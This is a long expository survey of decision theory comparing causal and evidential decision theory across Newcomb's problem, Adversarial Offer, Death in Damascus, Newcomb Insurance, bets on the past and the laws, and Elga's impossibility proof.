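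In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent gets the million as long as the predictor expects her to take one box, however she reaches that decision. She can follow EDT, follow FDT or toss a coin whose outcome he can foresee. In the paper's phrase, the predictor "punishes two-boxers" rather than rational agents. By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair, and EDT outperforms CDT in it.

This doesn't contradict Wells, because a predictor can be indifferent to people's theories and still leave them with very different opportunities by the time they choose. Newcomb's problem therefore passes the test of fairness but not that of equal opportunity. The table shows how two-boxing followers of CDT fare under the standards, and how both theories fare when the boxes are transparent and the predictor is still right 99% of the time.

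| Standard | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity: same contents of the box | CDT beats EDT by $1,000 | Both beat one-boxers by $1,000 |
| Foreseeable return: same information | EDT beats CDT by $979,000 | Both beat one-boxers by $1,000 |
| Fair problem: payoffs depend on acts, not theories | EDT beats CDT by $979,000 | Both trail one-boxers by $979,000 |

The paper admits that fairness is hard to define precisely. Suppose someone punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The rule is stated only in terms of acts, but the FDT agent always loses and other agents may win. That seems unfair to the FDT agent, and the paper has no general way to turn such a problem into one that is equally unfair to another agent. The informal definition also seems too strict, since taken literally it would exclude the smoking lesion problem,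 where a lesion helps determine the outcome.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, uses a looser condition, which requires only that rewards and punishments not refer to the agent's theory. Greene compares decision problems to drug trials and argues that people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they have different trials in mind. In one trial, the experimenter varies the act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the prediction, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more. In another, the experimenter varies the agent's decision theory. That trial has to begin when the agent adopts the theory, before the prediction, so a theory that recommends one-boxing causes the predictor to put the million in the box.

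Greene prefers the second trial, because it seems odd that being rational would stop people from reaching their goals. Problems that penalize agents simply for following a particular theory don't belong in that trial, just as nobody would call a flu treatment ineffective because someone had poisoned the patients who received it.

On this approach, Newcomb's problem is a win for EDT only if the agent adopts her theory before the prediction. Greene says that if the predictor made his prediction before she was born, the experiment tests whatever produced her rather than her theory. A CDT agent who could bind herself before the prediction would bind herself to one-box. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke in the lesion problem, since that wouldn't protect her from cancer. So even if one accepts the second trial and CDT agents do worse in Newcomb's problem, choosing a policy early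 could help them.

Greene doesn't think that the riches of one-boxers vindicate EDT either. With transparent boxes, EDT's followers end up as poor as CDT's, and in the smoking lesion problem they give up the pleasure of smoking for no benefit. Greene concludes that anyone who wants the theory with the best results needs a third one. EDT can still beat CDT in Newcomb's problem without being the best theory overall.

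### Can results in imagined problems justify a theory?

Some recent writers doubt that imagined results can settle the choice between theories. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that "winning" gives very little guidance in any of its four meanings. Avoiding strategies that are certain to leave the agent worse off is compatible with a very wide range of beliefs and decision rules. Good results in the long run require many chances to try again, and good results in the past are a guide only if one has reason to expect the same causes to keep operating. The fourth meaning, doing what seemed right before one had a theory, appeals to intuition rather than measuring performance. They conclude that people also need principles they find convincing in their own right.

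Evidential and causal decision theorists agree about how much one-boxers and two-boxers receive in Newcomb's problem, but disagree about whether to hold the contents of the opaque box fixed when comparing the two choices. The amounts received can't settle that disagreement. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a well-defined fact about which theory is better, comparing the dispute to arguments about the best programming language.

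In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) makes a related objection to decision theorists who start with a verdict, such as that one should smoke in the lesion problem, and then look for a theory that delivers it. DiGiovanni compares them to a friend who plays a dice game at a casino and explains that it seemed obvious he should play, so it made sense to assign high probabilities to the outcomes where he wins. To say that someone should smoke is to claim that there are good reasons to smoke, so the verdict can't be one of those reasons.

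One of DiGiovanni's examples is Demski's statement in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that CDT solves the robot problem "correctly". The criticism applies to inferring that CDT is the better theory from Demski's calculation that CDT smoke-lovers earn more. It doesn't apply to the calculation itself, which doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about what a robot should do.

DiGiovanni still uses verdicts to look for reasons. DiGiovanni traces the usual verdict on the lesion problem to the idea that deciding isn't about "managing the news", or choosing an act because it would be evidence of something good. DiGiovanni also finds it intuitive that one should cooperate with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma. The reason seems to be that the copy is logically guaranteed to do the same, but choosing for that reason looks a lot like managing the news. Someone who holds both verdicts has to explain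 why the guarantee matters and the lesion doesn't, or give up one of the verdicts.

One objection is that a strong intuition may be evidence of a good reason that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni answers that people almost never find out whether such intuitions were right, so they have little reason to trust them. DiGiovanni also suggests that the same reasoning would undermine most Dutch book arguments, which would include those about Sleeping Beauty. That may go too far, because losing money however a coin lands seems to be a reason to avoid a set of bets, not merely a verdict about them.

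If DiGiovanni is right, the dispute about Newcomb's problem should depend on what a choice can make a difference to. DiGiovanni cites two arguments about this. Joe Carlsmith asks why, if physics fixes both the past and the future, it should be stranger to think we make a difference to the past than to the future. Wolfgang Spohn argues that someone facing the boxes may discover that she was committed to one-boxing all along. Her commitment would then have caused the prediction, and even CDT would recommend taking one box. A defender of CDT can answer Carlsmith that her present actions cause some future events but no past ones, whether or not physics fixes both. She can answer Spohn that many people who face the boxes had no prior commitment and still have to choose.

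## Does CDT lose money to sellers who predict it, or to its own copy?

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can blame their small winnings on the predictor, who left the other box empty. They still gain $1,000, so they would have done no better by refusing to play. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed a problem where a CDT agent loses money on average, even though she could have declined to play and lost nothing.

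### Two boxes for a dollar each

In a problem called Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes, B₁ and B₂, which cost $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. Both believe his predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer is risk-neutral and has no random device whose outcome the seller can't predict.

Whichever box she buys, it holds $3 only if the seller was wrong, which has probability 0.25, so her average return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An EDT agent values buying either box at −$0.25 and declining at $0, so she declines.

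A CDT agent uses the probabilities she had before she took her own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted B₁ or B₂, and p₀ her probability that he predicted no purchase. B₁ then contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and B₂ with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 0.5 or more. She values that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, and buys it. As soon as she has paid, she treats her purchase as evidence, concludes that the box is probably empty, and regrets buying it, which she could have foreseen.

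Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a predictor who rewards followers of a rival theory can't make anyone choose to lose money when declining is free. Nobody has much reason to hand out the millions in Newcomb's problem, but a seller who can predict CDT agents has a strong reason to make them this offer.

CDT buyers also can't easily blame their losses on worse opportunities. Suppose the seller predicted that a buyer would choose B₁, so only B₂ contains money. About three in four CDT buyers in this position buy B₁ and lose $1, and one in four buys B₂ and gains $2, for an average of −$0.25. EDT agents who face the same boxes, because the seller misjudged them, decline and get $0. A defender of CDT can reply that the seller usually predicts that EDT agents won't buy, so most of them decline when both boxes contain money and either would have given them a $2 profit. By the equal-opportunity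 standard, then, EDT agents waste a good opportunity. But CDT agents also waste one, since they could have declined and lost nothing.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

In the second version, the seller makes his prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays him $0.20. Nobody has predicted whether she will pay, and she can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

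A CDT agent knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday if she gets the chance. Because she isn't making that choice now, she predicts its outcome as an outside observer would, and expects to lose $0.25. She therefore pays $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. That is a certain loss, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An agent who used EDT on Monday and knew that she would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem is the choice CDT makes on Tuesday.

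A CDT agent would also pay to bind herself to one-boxing before Newcomb's predictor scanned her brain, and an EDT agent would pay to do so before she looked into two transparent boxes. In those cases, the agent later changes her mind because she has been scanned or has seen what is in the boxes. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, which is one reason Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this inconsistency much worse.

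A CDT agent could avoid the sure loss by following on Tuesday the policy she would have chosen on Monday. "Buy nothing" is $0.20 better than "pay to cancel" whatever the boxes contain. But this doesn't help in the first version, where she makes her only choice after the prediction.

To avoid this loss, a CDT agent would need to choose her policy before the seller makes the prediction. Committing to decline would then cause the seller to expect it, and an agent who can't randomize privately would prefer an average of $0 to an average of −$0.25. Choosing a policy early also helps CDT in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that causalists can accept this remedy, because it makes rational choice depend on irrelevant history. For example, if an agent happened to decide whether to eat a peppermint before Newcomb's predictor scanned her, the policy that looked best then would be to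 take one box later.

### Can the buyer become unpredictable?

A seller can exploit a CDT agent in this way only if he can predict her. Neal asks whether one could show that Adversarial Offer is impossible to realise, but leaves the question open. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller needs very little accuracy. If he is right with probability 1/2 + ε and uses X dollars in place of $3, a CDT agent buys when X is above 2, and he profits when X is below 2/(1 − 2ε). A seller who is right 55% of the time could use $2.10. The buyer would expect to gain at least $0.05 but would lose $0.055 on average. Many people are at least that predictable. After about 2.2 million rounds, one online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost.

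Another reply is that the buyer stops deliberating too early. As in Death in Damascus, leaning towards one option makes the other look better. If she keeps updating, she ends up undecided between the boxes, and something other than reasoning has to break the tie. Whether this helps her depends on how well the seller can predict the tie-break. If he can only guess, he is right half the time and she gains $0.50 on average. If he is right 75% of the time, she still loses $0.25 on average.

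Suppose the agent has a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict. Orthodox CDT never requires her to toss it, because by her own estimate tossing can't have a higher expected value than choosing the better of the two boxes. An agent who breaks ties alphabetically still follows CDT and is easy to predict.

A version of CDT that accepts only ratifiable choices does require the buyer to toss the coin, because buying B₁, buying B₂ and declining are all unratifiable. If she knew she was going to decline, for instance, she would think each box at least 75% likely to be full and would want to buy one. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond with a seller who leaves both boxes empty if he predicts that she will randomise, so that randomising isn't ratifiable either. This seller may lose his customers, because a CDT agent who expects empty boxes won't buy one. They then add a seller who watches the buyer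 and removes the money if he sees her toss a coin. Tossing it now *causes* the boxes to be empty, so CDT agents avoid it, and the original argument applies again. A commenter objected that it is unfair to let a predictor respond to whether an agent randomises and not just to what she does. The objection seems stronger against a seller who guesses at a private process in her head than against one who sees her toss a coin.

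The buyer's self-knowledge matters as much as the coin. Suppose she and the seller both know how likely she is to choose each option, but he can't foresee her draw. He can be right 75% of the time only if she gives one option a probability of at least 0.75. If that option is B₁, she knows that B₂ is probably full and shifts towards B₂. If it is declining, she knows that both boxes are probably full and starts to buy. So no strategy that lets him be right 75% of the time is stable. Exploration aside, she settles on buying each box half the time, the seller can only guess, and she gains $0.50 on average.

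These are the conditions of Demski's Theorem 1, so an EDT agent does the same. Self-knowledge made EDT agents as poor as CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, but here it leaves both richer than an EDT agent who lacks it and gets 0. CDT loses money in Adversarial Offer only if the seller knows something about the buyer's act that the buyer doesn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this will often be the case. For example, if the buyer is a deterministic program, someone with its source code can run it to see what it will do, while the buyer may not know its own output until it has finished running.

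### A coin for sale in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, an agent who can toss a private coin halves her chance of dying. In Ahmed's Dicing with Death (2014), a merchant charges a small fee for the coin toss. Death foresees whether the agent will stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo, or pay to let the coin decide, but he can't foresee how the coin lands. Suppose survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and the fee is d. An EDT agent values either city at about 0 and the coin at 5 − d, so she pays.

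Lu's *On Dicing with Death* shows in detail that a CDT agent never pays for the coin. Whatever she believes about where Death is waiting, her values for the two cities add up to 10. At least one city is therefore worth 5 or more to her, while buying the coin is worth only 5 − d. The argument about the two boxes has the same form.

The result again depends on how the CDT agent's indecision ends. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz distinguishes four cases by what Death can foresee, and calculates the average payoffs assuming that a CDT agent stays undecided until something breaks the tie.

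| Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT wins only in the third case, which Ahmed assumes. Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision there. An undecided agent can be certain that Death will meet her, so every definite option looks better than staying undecided. But if she becomes sure that she will buy the coin, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and she could save the fee by going straight to Aleppo. No choice or state of indecision is stable, so CDT gives her no advice without an added rule for such cases. A rule that ranked unstable states by their expected utility, judged from within each state, would favour the coin.

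Schwarz raises the fee for the coin to both of the agent's arms, to weaken the intuition that she should obviously buy it. If she is sure that she will buy it, she also believes that she could ride to Aleppo without the coin, with the same chance of survival, and keep her arms.

Lu also defends CDT, and argues that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can foresee people's choices so well but not a coin toss. Lu thinks that once this is explained, it is no longer clear that buying the coin is sensible. Schwarz's four cases support the claim that the story is incomplete, since the winner changes with the details of Death's powers. But the third case is coherent, and in it people who buy the coin survive much more often. *Cheating Death in Damascus* instead concludes that CDT considers too few of the ways the world might depend on an act.

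### Caution and uncertain beliefs

The CDT buyer's $0.50 also assumes that she has a single set of probabilities. She might instead consider several, including one on which B₁ is 75% likely to be empty and another on which B₂ is, and judge each option by the probabilities worst for it. Each box is then worth −$0.25 to her, and she declines. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more on any set of probabilities. This is probably the best of the repairs that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider, since it avoids the loss and keeps the causalist's main principle. But she has to turn down both boxes while certain that at least one of them contains $3.

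Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, makes a similar proposal about a problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which an agent can take a risky option or play it safe. Solomon argues that CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral. A causalist can therefore either play it safe or reject the intuition that favours safety, on the ground that risk aversion is irrational.

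In Adversarial Offer, a buyer who thinks the boxes equally likely to be full would have to refuse an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1, as many people would. But a seller who was right 90% of the time could put $9 in each full box and still make an average of $0.10 per sale. The buyer would then have to refuse an even chance of gaining $8 or losing $1, which takes a lot of caution.

Neither repair helps with a problem by Dmitri Gallow, whose work Schwarz discusses alongside the cancelled sale in *More troublesome sequential choices*. The agent first picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, for free. She may then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor who is certain to be right about her final box has left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill for $100 in the third. Suppose she has picked A, so she will end up with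 A or B.

| Predicted final box | Keep A | Pay $60 for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | +$40 |
| B | −$100 | −$60 |

Exchanging is $40 better in both rows, so a CDT agent pays to exchange, however cautious she is and whatever probabilities she gives the rows. The predictor foresaw this and left B empty, so she loses $60. An EDT agent keeps A, which she expects to be empty, and loses nothing.

Over the two steps, the CDT agent paid $60 for a box she could have picked for free, although her second choice did save her from a bill for $100. Gallow described this problem in the comments under Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. Schwarz replied that it matters whether the predictor can foresee how the agent makes up her mind at the start. If he can't, all three predictions are equally likely and she should keep her box. If he can, Schwarz agreed that she has to pay, and called the case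 "still worrying".

### Newcomb Insurance

Gallow's agent makes two choices that each seem reasonable but are clearly bad together. Ahmed had used a similar conflict between single choices and sequences to attack the main argument for two-boxing, which is that nobody should choose an act if she knows that some particular alternative would leave her better off. He thinks that any reason to accept this principle for single acts is also a reason to accept it for sequences, and that CDT violates it for sequences.

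In his example, Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 only if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before the opaque box is opened, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* gives these as her total payoffs.

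| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When she reaches the bet, a CDT agent bets "right", because the predictor is very reliable. Knowing this in advance, she one-boxes if she thinks the predictor expected one-boxing and two-boxes if she thinks he expected two-boxing. In either case, she knows that making the opposite choice of boxes and then betting "wrong" would earn her $50 more, whatever the predictor did.

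An EDT agent one-boxes, bets "right" and makes about $125, so she follows the first of these two inferior sequences. This isn't a problem for her, because she never accepted the principle. A CDT agent makes either $125 or $25, so she doesn't lose money, but the case does challenge her reasons for two-boxing.

Schwarz replies that an agent controls only what she is doing now and should treat her later choices like another person's. She is then in the same position as a prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma, who cannot bring about the better joint outcome alone. Schwarz thus keeps the principle for single acts and explains why it fails for sequences.

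In this example, giving a CDT agent more control can even make her poorer. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT that picks the best of the stable choices, which here means the agent one-boxes, bets "right" and makes $125. But suppose she can choose a complete plan after the prediction, and has a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee. One-boxing and betting "right" is then no longer stable, because she could switch both steps at once and make $175. The only stable plan is to let the coin choose the boxes and then bet "wrong", which averages $75.

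### Matching pennies in full view

Demski, in the course of arguing that CDT and EDT should agree, described an agent who keeps playing a game that she always loses. She plays matching pennies against an opponent who sees her move first. She always gets 0, but whichever move she makes, the other one would have given her 1 if the opponent's move had stayed the same. Demski's CDT agent evaluates her moves in just this way. She ends up choosing whichever side she least expects herself to choose, and values each move at 1/2. Now add the option of not playing, which pays a sure 1/4. An EDT agent knows that she gets 0 whenever she plays, so she takes the 1/4. The CDT agent keeps playing for a 1/2 that never comes. (Demski wrote "EDT agent" in this last step, but the reasoning applies only to CDT.)

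The example counts against ordinary CDT only if it is changed so that the opponent perfectly predicts the agent's move instead of seeing it. She would then still play even with the usual causal graph, as in Adversarial Offer. If the opponent sees her move and then responds, her move causes his response, so a CDT agent with a normal causal graph would also value both moves at 0 and take the 1/4. Demski's agent goes wrong because she is mistaken about what would happen if she chose differently, which is how Demski suggested reading the case.

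Demski concluded that an agent's beliefs about what her acts would bring about shouldn't contain systematic errors that experience could correct. This rule doesn't constrain her beliefs about acts she never takes, since experience can't correct those beliefs.

### Betting against one's own reasoning

Demski turned this into a betting argument in 2019 and published a more careful version in 2020. The argument applies whenever the agent might take an act a for which E[U | a] differs from E[U | do(a)]. A bookie sells her a bet on that difference just before she chooses, and buys it back at a lower price while she chooses.

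For example, suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a 99%-accurate predictor is 99% likely to two-box. She gives the million a probability of 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, so under CDT one-boxing is worth $19,800 to her, but her expected winnings conditional on one-boxing are $990,000. For $2, the bookie sells her a certificate that is void if she two-boxes. If she one-boxes, it pays her the amount by which her winnings exceed $19,800, and she owes the bookie any shortfall. Before she chooses, she uses ordinary conditional probabilities to value the certificate at 0.01 × ($990,000 − $19,800) = $9,702, so she buys it.

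While she is choosing, the bookie offers her $1 for the certificate. If she two-boxes, the certificate is void. If she one-boxes, her expected payoff under CDT is $19,800, so the certificate is worth nothing to her. She therefore sells it back whichever choice she makes, and has lost $1. She learned nothing between the two offers, and the bookie never knew more than she did. An EDT agent who one-boxed would keep the certificate, because she would still value it at $970,200.

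Commenters on the two versions raised several objections, including that the agent won't pay anything for the certificate if she is certain she will two-box. Demski accepted this limit and added that the bookie can extract less as the act becomes less probable.

One commenter asked where the 1% comes from. Suppose the agent always intends to two-box, but exploration occasionally makes her one-box. She then sells the certificate only when she two-boxes as intended, in which case it is void, and keeps it in the rare cases where it pays, so the bookie has no guaranteed profit. Demski replied that although this agent avoids the guaranteed loss, CDT would still advise an agent who was about to one-box to sell the certificate, and a theory of rational choice should give good advice even to agents who don't always follow it. This objection is weaker than the claim that CDT agents lose money, and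 it doesn't show that they earn less.

The same commenter considered an agent who is uncertain only because she expects to learn something before she acts. Then her values at the two times may differ for a good reason, and the contract has to specify which values it uses. Under one choice she doesn't sell the contract back, and under the other she never buys it.

Another objection was that buying a bet on one's own act can change the act. Demski answered that the bookie can make the stakes too small to affect the choice, but conceded that this was not entirely convincing. An earlier exchange shows why the stakes must be small. An agent can go left for 0 or right for −10. When she goes right, it is almost always because a cosmic ray hit her, and being hit is worth −1,000. A commenter pointed out that a bet large enough to tempt her to go right would give her an ordinary reason to do so, and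 going right would no longer indicate a cosmic ray. Demski's revised bet was priced at a millionth of a unit.

Demski concluded that EDT and CDT should assign the same value to any act the agent might take, and that a good account of causation has to make them match. Demski did not present the argument as a victory for EDT. A causalist who accepted the conclusion would have to redraw her causal graph or give up two-boxing in some cases.

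### Playing against a copy

No predictor is needed if the agent plays against someone who reasons exactly as she does. In a game from *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a fair coin determines whether two boxes each contain $60 or are both empty. The agent has one box and her clone has the other. If she opens hers, she gets the $60 if it is there and pays $40 if the box is empty. She also pays $40 if her clone opens an empty box. She doesn't care what the clone gets.

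| | Clone opens | Clone doesn't open |
|---|---|---|
| She opens | −$10 | +$10 |
| She doesn't open | −$20 | $0 |

A CDT agent opens her box because opening it is worth $10 more whatever her clone does. Her clone also opens its box, and she averages −$10. An EDT agent expects her clone to make the same choice she does, so she leaves her box shut and gets $0.

Schwarz then adds a bet that costs $65 and pays $140 if the boxes are empty. (The post describes the bet as paying if the boxes contain money, but its payoff table requires the reverse.) The bet is worth $5 on average, and everyone should accept it. A CDT agent now loses $5 whether the boxes are full ($60 − $65) or empty (−$80 + $75). EDT agents gain $5 on average.

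Schwarz is still convinced that CDT is right. The CDT agent's partner is a clone who opens its box, so no choice gets her more than −$5, and she would average −$15 if she left her own box shut. With an EDT agent as her partner, she would average +$15. This defence is much stronger here than in Adversarial Offer, where the buyer could get 0 whatever the seller had done.

In that game, the CDT agent gains by opening if her clone doesn't. But copies can do badly even when neither could gain at the other's expense. Suppose two copies each choose A or B without communicating. Each gets 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently.

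Let p be a CDT agent's probability that her copy will choose B. A is worth 1 − p to her and B is worth 2p, so she chooses A whenever p is below 1/3. If copies of her have always chosen A, she has good reason to set p low. She and her copy then both choose A again, and each gets 1. An EDT agent who is sure her copy will choose as she does values A at 1 and B at 2, so she chooses B, and she and her copy each get 2.

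The EDT agent can win this way without a predictor, a gap in memory or an unusual causal graph, but her choice must be strong evidence of the copy's. If she expects the copy to choose A with probability 0.99 when she chooses A, the probability that it chooses B when she chooses B must be at least 0.495. If she already knows that both of them follow the strategy "A with probability 0.99" and draw separately, that probability is only 0.01. A is then worth 0.99 to her and B only 0.02, so she chooses A, like the CDT agent.

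CDT allows the copies to choose B. If each starts with p above 1/3, both choose B and do as well as EDT agents. A CDT agent could also avoid A by choosing her policy before anyone copied her, since that choice would cause both copies to choose B. Without such a chance, copies who have settled on A have no causal reason to leave it, even though both know they would be better off if both chose B.

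## Can EDT win bets on the past with no predictor involved?

Arif Ahmed's bets on the past work without a predictor or a copy of the agent. The agent only has to accept determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time fix everything that happens. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed (2014) argues that, under CDT, such an agent should take a bet she is certain to lose when she could take one she is certain to win.

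### Betting on the Past

Bob has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it, and the agent must take one of two bets. P says that the past state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

A CDT agent can't influence the past, so she gives P the same probability p whichever bet she considers. Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 to her and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more for every value of p, so she takes it. The past therefore didn't cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. An EDT agent sees that P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1. She values Bet 2 at $1 and Bet 1 at −$1, so she takes Bet 2 and wins $1.

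A defender of CDT can still say that the EDT agent had better opportunities, since P was true for her and Bet 1 would have paid $10. But under determinism, nobody who takes Bet 1 can win that $10. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a two-boxer does leave with $1,001,000 when the predictor makes a mistake.

Choosing a policy early doesn't help the CDT agent either. If P is about the state of the world 10,000 years ago, any commitment she could make would come after it. She might do better if Bob let her decline. If she expects to decline, she knows that P is false, so both bets look bad and she has no reason to change her mind. But if she starts with p above 1/11 and doesn't reconsider, she takes Bet 1 anyway. Even if she declines, she gets $1 less than the EDT agent.

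### What the bet is about

Ahmed's first wording of P may not make EDT and CDT disagree. Schwarz argues in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that this wording seems to mean only that the agent takes Bet 2 and doesn't do so by chance. The agent can make that false by taking Bet 1, so she can influence whether P is true, and a CDT agent takes Bet 2 as well.

Bob also needs a way to find out whether P is true. Ahmed suggests that Bob could watch which bet she takes. But then the payment depends on her act, not on the past, so a CDT agent again takes Bet 2.

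Ahmed has a more precise version that avoids both problems. It names a particular system of deterministic laws. The proposition is that those laws and the state of the world 10,000 years ago together entail that the agent will lower her hand. Nobody offers her a bet, but she strongly wants the proposition to be true and mildly enjoys raising her hand. A CDT agent raises her hand, and an EDT agent lowers it.

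In this version the EDT agent wins only the satisfaction of a wish about the remote past. A machine could pay her in money if it had recorded the ancient state of the world and calculated what followed, but it would then be a predictor. Schwarz thinks the case looks like Newcomb's problem anyway, with the ancient state as the prediction, and leans towards raising the hand. People who already take two boxes may well agree.

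### Betting on the laws

Ahmed's companion case is harder for causalists to accept. An agent is 90% sure that a deterministic system of laws, L, is true. She can affirm L by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down, and she wants only to affirm truths and deny falsehoods. An EDT agent affirms L, because she expects a 90% chance of being right.

A CDT agent who kept her 90% confidence in L whatever act she considered would affirm it too. But many causalists ask what would happen if she did each act, and answer with David Lewis's account of counterfactuals. On that account, if she had acted differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small violation of the actual laws would have led to the different act. So if L is true and she denies it, L would have been false if she had affirmed it.

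The table gives her probability of being right under this account, depending on which act L and the past together entail.

| | L and the past entail affirming | L and the past entail denying |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm L | 0.9 | 0 |
| Deny L | 1 | 0.1 |

Denying is better by 0.1 in both columns, so this CDT agent denies a theory she is 90% sure of. If L is true, she is wrong and the EDT agent is right, though both live under the same laws. Schwarz shares Ahmed's intuition here and considers this case the real challenge to CDT.

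### Elga's proof

Elga (2021) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that causalists cannot get both of the answers they are likely to want by adopting a better account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. The proof covers every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent does it, including EDT and the best-known forms of CDT.

Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and suppose the agent thinks D more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she will raise her hand now. She faces two problems, and her beliefs are the same in both. In Betting on the Laws, she gets 1 for raising her hand if D is true, or for keeping it down if D is false. In Newcomb on the Past, she gets M (corresponding to the million dollars) if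 H is true, whatever she does, and a further T (corresponding to the thousand) if she keeps her hand down. A causalist would like to raise her hand in Betting on the Laws and keep it down in Newcomb on the Past.

If D is true, she can't raise her hand when H is false or keep it down when H is true. Elga's key assumption is that these impossible combinations also have probability zero when she supposes an act.

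| On the supposition that she | D and H | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. Raising her hand is better in Betting on the Laws only if a > d + f. Keeping it down is better in Newcomb on the Past only if

M(a + b) < Md + T.

Causalists want this to hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b can't be greater than d. Together, the two conditions give d + f < a ≤ d − b, so b + f < 0. Since probabilities can't be negative, no theory of this kind gives both answers.

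Elga's second argument makes the source of the conflict easier to see. A causalist would like to hold the probabilities of D and H fixed, because the agent influences neither. Suppose D has probability 0.9 and H has 0.5. If the agent raises her hand, D can be true only if H is, so D can't be more probable than H, and the two probabilities can't both stay fixed. A CDT agent who kept both anyway would have to give some probability to raising her hand in a world whose laws and past entail that she doesn't.

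Elga's agent has the same beliefs in both problems but values different things, so in at least one of them she is ignorant or mistaken about her own values. Demski's robots had the same defect. Elga replies that one could describe the agent's beliefs using possibilities that leave out her values. Then the proof would not depend on that defect.

### Changing the past or the laws

An EDT agent raises her hand in both of Elga's problems. A causalist could do the same by adopting a view that Elga traces to Cian Dorr, on which the past would have been different if she had acted differently, but the laws would have been the same. Schwarz prefers this view to EDT but is not happy with it. On this view, the agent in the precise version of Betting on the Past should lower her hand because the past state she wants would then have obtained. But her act wouldn't have caused that state, and lowering her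 hand isn't good in itself, so it is hard to see what makes it the better act.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment rewords P so that even this kind of CDT agent loses. The new P is that the laws of nature, combined with the state the world was *actually* in at noon yesterday, entail that she will take Bet 2. If she holds the laws fixed, she holds P fixed too, so she takes Bet 1 and loses $1.

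Schwarz warns about the word "actually" in such bets. Someone who bets that everything is just as it actually is can't lose. But if she had taken the opposite bet, something would have been different from how it actually is, so it seems she would have won that bet too. The puzzle comes from letting "actually" refer to different worlds. Kment stipulates that it always refers to the real one, though this makes the bet less natural to think about.

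Another approach is to hold both the past and the laws fixed, even when together they rule out the act. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, propose doing this with "impossible worlds", which are descriptions of how things could not be. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if the agent had acted differently. With impossible worlds, a CDT agent can affirm the laws and still take both boxes, because she has dropped Elga's key assumption. But as Kment notes, she still takes Bet 1 in Betting on the Past, which is the wrong answer.

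Sandgren and Williamson (2020) had dealt with that case separately in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*. They propose that the agent ignore any outcome that she is certain would break the laws of nature, given her act. Winning Bet 1 and losing Bet 2 are such outcomes, so she values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, and takes Bet 2.

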